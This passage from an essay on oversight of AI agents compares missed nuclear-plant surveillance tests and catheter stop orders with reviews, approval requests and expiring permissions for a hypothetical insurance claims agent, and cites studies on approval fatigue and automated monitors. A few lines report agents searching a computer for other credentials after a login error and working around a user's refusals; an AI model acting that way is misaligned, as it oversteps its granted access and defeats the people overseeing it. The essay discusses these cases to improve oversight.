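The delay period starts when someone discovers the missed test, not when the grace period ends. If the supervisor had noticed in June, the delay would have started in June. The rules therefore work only if someone regularly compares the tests staff have done with the tests that were due.

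### A technician who had two reminders

Staff at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York had to calculate each month how much radiation the plant's gas releases could have caused off site. In *LER 90-08 Supplement 1*, Volza and Firlit (1990) explained to the NRC how the plant missed the calculation due by midnight on 1 April 1990.

Someone reminded the technician on 30 March and again on 31 March, and he said he would do the work. When he tried, he couldn't find a data sheet he needed. He moved on to other tests and forgot. Colleagues noticed at about nine the next morning and finished the work within an hour, using other records. The dose was within the limits.

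This is a clear failure of prospective memory. The technician knew what to do and intended to do it, but the missing sheet interrupted him, and nothing later reminded him of the calculation. His two reminders came before he started, when he didn't need them. The engineer could forget in the same way if the log failed to download on Friday and she turned to something else while she waited.

Other people could have caught the omission. The plant had set its own earlier deadline at 1.15 times the interval, which for a monthly test falls about three days before the grace period ends. The part-time planner didn't track that deadline properly. The overdue work had also appeared on a list for four days in a row, but the chemistry supervisor hadn't reviewed the list, and the people who knew about the problem didn't pass it on.

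Volza and Firlit give the root cause as "personnel error". The plant disciplined the people involved and replaced the part-time planner with a full-time one. Supervisors had to review the overdue list, and another department began telling the chemistry supervisor which tests were due. These last two measures look the most useful because neither relies on the technician's memory. The supervisor still has to remember to open the list, though.

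Volza and Firlit also list 17 earlier reports of missed or late tests from 1987 to 1989. After some of these, the plant had made corrections only in the department responsible, which did not help the chemistry staff. After another, it had told a separate group to monitor all tests, which should have prevented the 1990 omission but didn't. A company with several AI agents could similarly make the mistake of fixing only the claims agent's reminders.

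### What the industry's figures show

The delay period is more generous than it used to be. Before 1987, missing a test could force a plant to shut down even if the equipment was probably fine. The NRC decided this was too strict because the vast majority of tests find that the equipment works, so it allowed a delay of up to 24 hours.

In 2000, the industry asked the NRC for more time to do missed tests. In the proposal, which Davis (2000) sent in *Forwarding of TSTFs*, the industry argued that staff can't do some tests within 24 hours and that others require a change in the plant's operation, which has its own risks. Plants had needed more than ten special exemptions for missed tests since 1996. The NRC approved a revised version of the proposal in 2001.

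To support the proposal, the industry had searched 11,393 event reports that plants filed between 1995 and 1998, and found 170 about missed tests. In 12 of those cases, the equipment failed when staff finally did the test, and in all 12 nobody had done that test on that equipment before. The industry found no case where equipment failed a test that staff normally did but had missed.

The 170 reports are about 1.5% of all the reports. As with the pilots' reports, this isn't the rate at which people miss checks, and the proposal doesn't give the number of tests that were due. Skay calls missed tests "a very small fraction" of those performed each year, but gives no figure. The NRC's inspectors couldn't easily supply one either, because they look at only a sample. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Nuclear Power Plant Surveillance Test Inspection Program* (2020) says they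 must inspect 13 to 21 samples per site each year.

The absence of failures in ordinary tests is reassuring, but there were too few cases to rule them out. Even if each of the other 158 reports concerned one ordinary test, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The industry also had an interest in the result, since it was asking for looser rules. Still, the contrast with the tests that nobody had ever done is striking. A simple explanation is that any fault in a pump that passed last month's test is probably recent, while a fault in a pump that nobody has ever tested could date from when the plant was built.

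### Checks that nobody scheduled

The NRC now asks for more evidence before staff can delay a test that they have never done. The NRC's *Case Study 8* (2009), which came out of a meeting with the industry, describes an electrical relay with one contact that nobody had tested. Staff could still use the delay period if tests of the neighbouring contacts, which were physically connected to it, gave good reason to think it worked. The later AP1000 rules keep a similar example but require a rigorous evaluation when staff have never done a test or haven't done it for a long time. Under these rules, staff also can't infer that equipment works just because similar equipment does.

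A recent case at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina involved maintenance rather than a surveillance test. In its *Response to Apparent Violation 05000395/2025004-01*, the plant's operator, Dominion Energy South Carolina, admitted that it had "failed to schedule and implement" suitable maintenance for part of an emergency pump. The part deteriorated unnoticed until the pump was out of service. The plant overhauled the pump regularly, but according to the NRC (2026), the overhaul instructions left out the necessary work. The NRC rated the problem as having low safety significance.

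No alarm would have helped, because a reminder can't prompt a check that nobody has scheduled. Suppose the engineer's company gives the claims agent access to a mailbox in May, but nobody adds the agent's emails to the weekly log audit. Her alarm goes off every Friday, and she reads the payments carefully. By October, the record shows that she has never missed an audit, but nobody has looked at any of the emails the agent sent.

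A list of overdue checks wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it never included a check of the emails. Someone would have to compare everything the agent can do with everything that people check. This comparison also needs a date and an owner, or people will forget it too.

It would be easier to schedule the check when the agent gets the new access. When the NRC added tests to one plant's licence, it also set the first due date for each, one test interval after the change took effect. The engineer's company could similarly keep the mailbox access off until someone has entered a first review date and a reviewer's name.

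### A consequence for a missed review

The rules for nuclear plants also specify in advance what happens if staff miss a test. Without such rules, an overdue check can stay overdue indefinitely. *Violations of the Nuclear Safety Basis* (2020), by staff of the DNFSB, the board that oversees US defence nuclear sites, describes how unclear requirements allowed some facilities to operate outside their approved safety conditions for potentially unlimited periods. The board's staff found that people at these sites cared about safety and wanted to follow the rules.

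For the claims agent, the company might count a Friday log as read on time until Monday noon. (The nuclear grace period would end on Sunday morning, too early for someone who doesn't work weekends.) If nobody has read it by then, the engineer's manager gets a message, and someone has until Wednesday to read the log. To extend that deadline, the manager has to write down why it is safe for the agent to carry on. If nobody reads the log or approves an extension, the agent can still prepare payments but can't send them.

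The delay should not be available if there is already a sign of trouble. If a garage has just phoned to say it received the same payment twice, the company has no good reason to expect a clean log.

The company also has to be willing to enforce the consequence. If the agent stopped completely after the first missed Friday check, customers would have to wait for their money, and managers would probably start granting exemptions, as the NRC had to. A milder penalty that nobody waives would be more useful. The engineer needs to know the penalty beforehand. At Nine Mile Point, the technician didn't realise that finishing after 1 April would break the plant's licence conditions.

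None of this is evidence that consequences make people forget less. Nine Mile Point had strict rules and still missed tests year after year. A set consequence for a missed check mainly limits how long the omission goes unnoticed and how much damage the agent can do in the meantime. Letting an agent's access expire on a set date limits that damage even if nobody notices the missed check.

### How an agent differs from a standby pump

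Skay's evaluation includes a formula for the risk of waiting longer between tests. It assumes that an idle component is equally likely to fail at any time. The average chance that it is broken is then

q = ½ × λ × T

where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The half is there because the chance starts at about zero after a successful test and rises steadily to λ × T just before the next one. If a pump has a 1% chance of failing each month and staff test it monthly, the chance that it is broken averages 0.5%. If they miss one test, the chance averages 1% over the two months and reaches 2% by the end. That is double the usual risk, but it is still small.

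An agent doesn't fit this formula well, because its risk can rise suddenly. The company may replace the model behind it or connect it to a new tool, or a storm may bring in thousands of claims of a kind it rarely handles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the claims agent has the pump's 1% chance of developing a fault in an ordinary month, and that each new model has a 10% chance of introducing one. If the engineer reviews the agent monthly and catches every fault, ordinary faults cause an average of 0.15 faulty days a month. A new model installed the day after her review adds an average of 2.9 faulty days, almost twenty times as many.

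Nuclear plants face this problem after maintenance, when equipment that passed its last test may no longer work. Staff must test it again before they can count it as ready for use, even if its next scheduled test is weeks away. According to *Case Study 8*, they usually can't use the delay period for these tests. By the same reasoning, the engineer should review the agent after every change of model or tools, with no delay period, and she shouldn't count her April review for a model that arrived in May.

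When staff can't fully test a pump until the plant is running, they can start the plant if they have tested the pump as far as possible and have no other reason to doubt it. The company could similarly try a new model on old claims, then let it settle a few small claims before it handles the rest.

Reviews after each change can't replace the monthly one, because some changes come without notice. A supplier may update the model without telling the engineer, and nobody announces a gradual shift in the kinds of claims customers make.

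An agent also works all day, whereas a standby pump is idle, so a broken pump does harm only if the plant needs it before the next test. If the claims agent starts paying garages twice, the company loses money from the first day. A missed review is therefore harder to excuse than a missed pump test, even when the agent has passed every previous review.

A review also gives a less clear result than a pump test, which has set criteria for passing. The engineer has to judge whether a log looks normal. Even in nuclear plants, staff can do a check on time and still miss the fault. gHale (2026) reports in *Special Inspection Ordered for IL Nuclear Plant* that routine checks at the Dresden plant in Illinois failed to reveal damage to a backup battery. Staff found the corroded connection only when it broke during maintenance.

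## Agent permissions: approval requests and renewal dates

An agent can't continue until someone answers its approval request, so missing one has a built-in consequence, whereas a nuclear plant needs written rules to give a missed test a consequence. The request also appears on the engineer's screen when she has to act, so unless she puts it off, she is very unlikely to forget it and much more likely to click "allow" without thinking.

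Renewing the agent's access is easier to forget, because nothing stops if access continues by default.

### How people answer approval requests

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and warned of approval fatigue.

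A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person will approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, but points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. That suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they would rather do the job another way.

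Programmers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

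In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But they can only do this when the danger is visible in the request. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security holes or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those cases the request was approved automatically, and in 31 it didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few reports involved both). Usually, then, nobody made a decision. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't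 post complaints about bad commands they refused.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing figures Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

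Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder considers the change less significant and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit either interpretation. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in one turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Someone also has to be watching to step in, and the claims agent's engineer isn't watching while she writes software.

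### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic also tested what people approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It missed six that the testers refused. Using both a tester and the automated check on every command would therefore have caught 943, only six more than the check alone.

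Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file would not have affected them, and people might take more care with their own company's database. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% would overstate the effect of fatigue.

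The catch rate was much higher in a browser game where players had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 of their decisions and found that they caught about two-thirds of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the game was about spotting them. Although 35% of players caught every threat, some did so by refusing nearly everything, and only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The engineer's work is closer to Anthropic's study, since a bad request from the claims agent would be rare and would come while she was thinking about something else.

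The automated check also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. According to Anthropic, the check usually detected the danger in these cases but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

### Limits on load and planted errors

If reviewers tire, a company could limit how much they review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer that depends on the risk of the actions and the period of time. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. Above the limit, it would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

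Suppose the claims agent sends the engineer 60 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. She doesn't have two hours a day for this, so she will spend ten seconds on each request instead. A limit of 20 requests a day would cut the time she needs to forty minutes. The other 40 can't wait in a queue until tomorrow, because another 60 will arrive then, and she would also have to remember to check the queue. The company would have to let the agent make small payments without asking, or have it make fewer payments.

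There is little evidence about where to set such a limit. In Anthropic's study, testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a limit alone would not have been enough. The fall after 50 requests might still suggest stopping before then.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. But every handover between reviewers can leave a check with no owner, as happened to the log audit whose reader changed teams in July.

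Reid and colleagues also propose testing reviewers with planted errors, which are requests that the company knows are bad, mixed into the real ones. For errors taken from past activity, someone with plenty of time first works out the right answer. Comparing that answer with what reviewers catch on a normal day shows how much they miss because of their workload. Anthropic's study was a large test of this kind. It shows that planted errors can reveal a weakness that wouldn't appear in an approval record, but not that they make reviewers more careful.

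Planted errors might make reviewers more watchful for a while. In the flight simulation described earlier, pilots' extra watchfulness after a threat mostly wore off within minutes. If reviewers are similar, a planted error each month would do little to keep them watchful.

Four planted errors are also too few to measure the engineer's catch rate well. If she catches three of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%. With one planted error a week for a year, catching 40 out of 50 would narrow that range to between 67% and 89%. A company with several reviewers would learn faster by pooling their results, and reviewers would probably behave more honestly if the company used the results to judge the workload rather than the reviewers.

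Another option is to ask less often and later. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes to files until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual approach and succeeded as often. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the filesystem held the other changes for the user to accept or reject. If the user forgets the review, the system fails safely because nothing becomes permanent. Holding changes for review works for files, but not for a payment already sent or a secret the agent has already read.

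### Rules that put the decision off

People could also decide in advance which actions an agent may take. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had set. The other seven, such as reading their bank transactions or posting publicly that they were travelling, went beyond those tasks.

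One group approved or refused each action. A language model let some actions through for the second group and referred the rest to them. The third group first set a rule (always allow, ask me, or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| How people controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
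| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected, because they rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action one by one. Yan doesn't establish why. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

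The gap between the groups may be inexact, because Yan recruited some participants directly into the rule-writing group instead of assigning them at random. People may also want some of the actions they didn't request. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and plenty of travellers would be glad of it. The tendency to choose "ask me" is clearer than the gap. If the engineer writes an "ask me" rule, she postpones the decision until a time when she is busy.

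### From a click to a permanent permission

Many approval requests also include an option to turn off future requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have skipped the requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a standing rule that allows some commands without approval, and most of those rules are so broad that the agent could run almost anything. The automated check ignores the broadest rules while it is on, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches the check off.

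So a choice someone made in two seconds to get rid of a request can become a permission with no end date. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what people want, because people may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline. The same caution should apply to a standing rule that began as a quick approval. One person they interviewed wanted a place to see which permissions were still active.

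Permissions that a company grants on purpose can outlive their use in the same way. Suppose a storm brings in thousands of claims, and on 4 May the company gives the claims agent access to a mailbox so that it can ask customers for missing documents. Someone was bound to remember to grant the access, because the agent couldn't do the job without it. By the end of June the backlog is gone, but nothing happens to remind anyone of the mailbox, and the unneeded access doesn't make the agent fail. The next chance to notice the leftover access is the review date, if whoever granted the access set one.

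Security standards do require such reviews. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a review of people's accounts and access at least every six months. For accounts used by software, which probably include an agent's, the company sets the interval after analysing the risk. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, also lets the organisation decide how often to review accounts. An organisation can comply with either and still leave the agent with mailbox access long after the storm, particularly if the reviewer sees that the agent has access but not why.

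### Three defaults

If nobody decides on 4 August, the default determines what happens to the mailbox access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer forgets one in four quarterly decisions. If the company sends weekly reminders after a missed date, she acts on half of them.

| If nobody acts | Access that the agent no longer needs | Access that the agent still needs | If the engineer has left the company |
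| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access continues until the next quarter | Lasts 30 days too long on average | Continues | Continues indefinitely |
| Access continues, with weekly reminders | Lasts 3 to 4 days too long on average | Continues | Continues indefinitely, with reminders that nobody reads |
| Access ends | Ends on time | Stops at up to one renewal in four | Ends on time |

Reminders do nearly as well as automatic expiry while someone is there to read them, and the two defaults differ most when nobody is there. The averages in the first row are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that forgetting in August doesn't affect the chance of forgetting in November. If she forgot in August because the date wasn't in her calendar, the November date probably won't be there either.

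Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' identities, combines reminders with expiry, according to its 2025 documentation. Each agent's identity has a human sponsor, who is notified when access with an end date is about to expire and can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. If the sponsor leaves the company, their manager takes over the role. This combination addresses the last column of the table better than a reminder alone, provided the access has an end date.

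Agents can also start other agents, and these may keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues recommend a time limit on each, so that an orphaned agent shuts itself down. In a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents but leave retirement, including withdrawing an agent's credentials, for future work.

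### Urinary catheters

Nobody seems to have measured how these defaults perform for AI agents, but hospitals have measured something similar. A urinary catheter stays in until someone decides to remove it, and the longer it stays, the greater the risk of infection. In *Are Physicians Aware of Which of Their Patients Have Indwelling Urinary Catheters?* (2000), Saint and colleagues asked doctors and medical students which of their patients had one. They were unaware of the catheter 28% of the time, and 41% of the time when the patient had no good reason for it, so they were more likely to overlook the catheters that most needed a decision.

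In a review of reminder systems for catheters, Meddings and colleagues (2010) pooled 14 studies of reminders that a patient still had a catheter and of stop orders, which call for removal after a certain time or once the patient no longer meets set conditions. With either, infections per day of catheter use fell by 52%, and patients had a catheter for 37% less time, or about 2.6 fewer days.

The review doesn't show a clear advantage for stop orders over reminders. Stop orders shortened catheter use by 0.30 standard deviations, a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Reminders shortened it by 1.54 standard deviations, but results varied so much between studies that chance could explain the effect. Most of the studies also compared a ward before and after the change, so other improvements on the ward may explain part of the reduction.

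A randomised trial of 692 patients at Canadian hospitals gives more reliable evidence and a more modest result (Loeb et al., 2008, *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*). Half the patients had a prewritten order telling nurses to remove the catheter once no listed reason for it applied. These patients had 1.7 fewer days of unnecessary catheter use than the others. Infection rates were similar in the two groups (19% and 20%). Staff had to put a catheter back in for 8.6% of patients with the order and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

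So a default of removal shortened unnecessary use without causing many mistaken removals. The nurses, though, acted on what they saw in the patient and a checklist, not on a clock. The nearest equivalent for the claims agent would be to write down in May why it has the mailbox ("to request documents until the storm backlog clears") and to let the claims manager, who will know when the backlog has cleared, remove the access without asking the engineer. An expiry date would then be the backstop. The need for a catheter is also easier to judge than the need for an agent's access, because a nurse can see most of the reasons for a catheter at the bedside, while an engineer may not know which other systems rely on the agent's work.

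### What automatic expiry costs

If the agent loses access it still needs, work stops. In the example with invented numbers, that could happen at up to one renewal in four, or about once a year for each permission. Advance notices should make it rarer, judging by how much an alarm helped the students who had to send an email. The company can also choose an expiry time that will cause less trouble, such as ten on a Tuesday morning, when the engineer is at her desk, rather than midnight on the last day of the quarter.

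An agent may also keep working after its access ends. Anthropic describes a case from its incident log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's files for other credentials. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. If the claims agent's mailbox access expires during a job, the company needs to be sure that the agent can't find a colleague's password in a shared folder. Ending its access between jobs would give it less reason to look for one.

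People can also get around expiry dates. After one bad morning without the agent, a manager may ask for access that never expires, which would return the company to the first row of the table. It would be safer to let anyone on the team grant a single short emergency extension, perhaps three days long.

The engineer may also renew everything without looking. A renewal notice is a kind of approval request, and the approval figures give no reason to expect people to read it closely when the answer has always been yes. This is an inference from programmers clicking through dozens of commands. A decision that comes four times a year could receive more thought, though it will probably receive less if it arrives as one of eighty notices.

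If the company has ten agents with eight permissions each, and every permission expires quarterly, someone has to make 320 renewal decisions a year. If only the ten riskiest permissions expire quarterly and the other seventy expire once a year, the number of decisions falls to 110. The notice could also show when the agent last used each permission. If the claims agent hasn't opened the mailbox since June, the engineer can let the access lapse without having to remember why it was granted.

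## Calendar and trigger rules for reviews in company policies and law

The engineer's company can choose its own renewal dates. Companies that develop AI models have also set their own review dates, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have added others. Most of these rules cover a model or a whole company, so few would make anyone open the claims agent's log. But they show which checks organisations tie to a date, which they tie to an event, and what happens if a check is late.

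Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, 30 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

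Anthropic must also analyse an individual model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists comparable frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies wrote these themselves, so the law is a firmer source of minimum intervals. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It also imposes an event-based duty to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to an analysis for the California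 Legislature.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer has given the office in writing. Under that wording, the due date prompts a company to summarize any assessments it has made, but not necessarily to make a new one.

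Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers can sign this code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also sets duties for deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as the engineer's company. These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

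| Duty | Who owes it | What it covers | Interval | Triggering event | If it is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk report, Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Models and company | 3 to 6 months | None for the full report; a much more capable or riskier model requires a separate analysis | The policy sets no penalty |
| Outside check of compliance, Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Company | About a year | None | The policy sets no penalty |
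| Framework review, SB 53 | Large developers | Company | 1 year | None; changes need publishing within 30 days | Civil penalties possible |
| Summary of internal-use risk, SB 53 | Large developers | Models used in-house, including as agents | 3 months, or another notified schedule | None | Civil penalties possible |
| Transparency report, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Model | None | Before deploying a new or substantially modified model | Civil penalties possible |
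| Framework assessment, EU Code | Developers that sign | Company | 12 months | Reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it | The Commission can investigate |
| Model report update, EU Code | Developers that sign | Model | 6 months for the most capable models | Material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident | The Commission can investigate; it may allow 15 business days' delay |
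| Monitoring, AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Deployed systems, including agents | None | A serious incident requires immediate notice | Not enforceable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keeping logs, AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Deployed systems, including agents | Keep for at least 6 months; no interval for reading | None | Not enforceable until December 2027 or August 2028 |

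AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* confirms SB 53's civil penalties, and the law also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A late Anthropic risk report wouldn't necessarily be illegal, because Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate document. For the European code, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. These include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

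Only the last two duties in the table apply directly to deployed agents, and they have no review date.

### An evaluation that finished three days late

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In the October 2024 entry, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed a few requirements it hadn't fully met. In one case, it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval.

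Anthropic says the extra days let its teams improve how they drew out the model's full abilities, which made the evaluations better, and it doesn't say that anyone forgot. This suggests staff were already working on the evaluations when the deadline passed, in which case another reminder would have made no difference. The company also called the definition of the interval ambiguous, so staff may not have agreed on the exact due date. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk. Under the nuclear plants' rules, a three-month test would have had a grace period of about 23 days.

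In response, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and defined it more clearly. A full assessment became due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Effective compute multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold. A fourfold increase doesn't happen on a set date, so someone has to keep measuring effective compute to know when a review is due.

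The company said the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. I find that plausible, but the company was also relaxing a rule it had just failed to meet.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced the risk reports, which cover its models together. In May it changed which events require a separate analysis. In July it allowed the 30-day gap between the period covered and publication, to avoid having to add very recent developments at short notice.

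On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved a target date in its safety plans, for the first phase of some ambitious research projects, from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to put the resources into another safety goal first. Recording the new date and the reason ten days before the old deadline was better than letting the deadline pass, because nobody has to work out later whether staff forgot. The engineer could likewise record her decision if she chose on a Thursday to leave the log until Monday.

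These are a company's accounts of its own delays, and they can't show how often developers miss reviews.

### Triggers that someone has to recognise

Anthropic's staff are unlikely to forget a risk report the way the engineer forgets a Friday log. The August report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so many people must have known it was coming. The policy also names an officer responsible for carrying it out, and outsiders are waiting for the result. Prospective memory experiments mostly test whether one person, working alone, remembers an intention, and I wouldn't use them to predict how often an organisation forgets a date that so many people know.

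They are more useful for triggers, because a trigger works only if someone notices the event and realises that it calls for a review. Some events are hard to miss. A team knows when it is releasing a new model, and the company can make the report a condition of release. Under the European code, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its report before it puts the changed version on the market. A forgotten report should therefore hold up the release, as an overdue test would hold up a nuclear start-up.

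Other events happen without anyone at the company causing them. Samwald and colleagues list a material change in how people use a model, a near miss involving a similar model, and new research that undermines earlier tests. Developers have to look for these events, as the participants in the household experiment did. The code directs developers to search media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, but it sets no interval. Sometimes another company's disclosure provides the cue. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

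The person who sees the event may also have no reason to think of the review. A programmer who connects a model to a new tool is thinking about whether the connection works, so "the model's capabilities have materially changed" is what the experiments call a nonfocal cue. Someone in another department may be responsible for the review and would recognise the cue, but never sees it.

Small changes are harder still, because each may seem too minor to count. In a hypothetical example, a company reviews a model after a 20% improvement, and each update improves it by 5%. If staff compare each version with the one before, no update will trigger a review. If they compare it with the last version they reviewed, the fourth update will trigger one, because the total improvement will have reached about 22%. Anthropic's rule for public releases uses the second comparison, since it refers to models whose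 risks the company has already analysed.

Many deadlines also start only when someone notices the event that triggers them. Under the European code, a first report on a serious incident is due two to 15 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for an internal model starts when the company determines that the model poses greater risks. This is reasonable, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but it means that a company that rarely looks for incidents could have a perfect record of reporting them on time.

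One requirement in the code should make triggers easier to recognise. A developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. This resembles an if-then plan and fits the finding that people remember better when the cue is specific.

The engineer could write that she will review the claims agent if it gains access to another system, if its daily payments double, or if a customer reports a payment they weren't owed. Software could watch for the first two and message her. For the third, the staff who answer the phones need to know that she wants to hear about such calls, and a button for reporting them on the form they already fill in would help.

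### Duties without a date

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The privacy association IAPP adds that this monitoring must be based on the system's instructions for use. If those instructions don't give an interval, the deployer has to choose one. Anthropic similarly promises to review "regularly" how it is carrying out its policy, without giving an interval, but the outside check is due about once a year.

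A vague duty like this is easy to put off because it is never clearly overdue. An engineer who has to monitor an agent "regularly" can go from weekly to monthly checks without breaking the rule on any particular day. The duty also has no cue until she sets one, so I expect her to depend heavily on chance reminders, as people in the diary studies did.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Software can do this automatically, so a company could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs. IAPP warns that mid-sized companies often have a retention policy but no proof that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

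The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs can create an unwritten deadline for audits. If a company deletes its logs as soon as the law allows, a yearly audit will find only the most recent half of the year's entries. A quarterly audit will find every entry, but if the reviewer misses one audit, the oldest unread entries will be about to be deleted by the next. A company that audits quarterly would therefore do well to keep its logs for longer than the legal minimum.

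These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

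The claims agent may not count as high-risk. If it does, the insurer might already meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, as the Act allows financial institutions to do. In either case, the Act probably doesn't require the engineer to read the log on Fridays.

### A date or an event, whichever comes first

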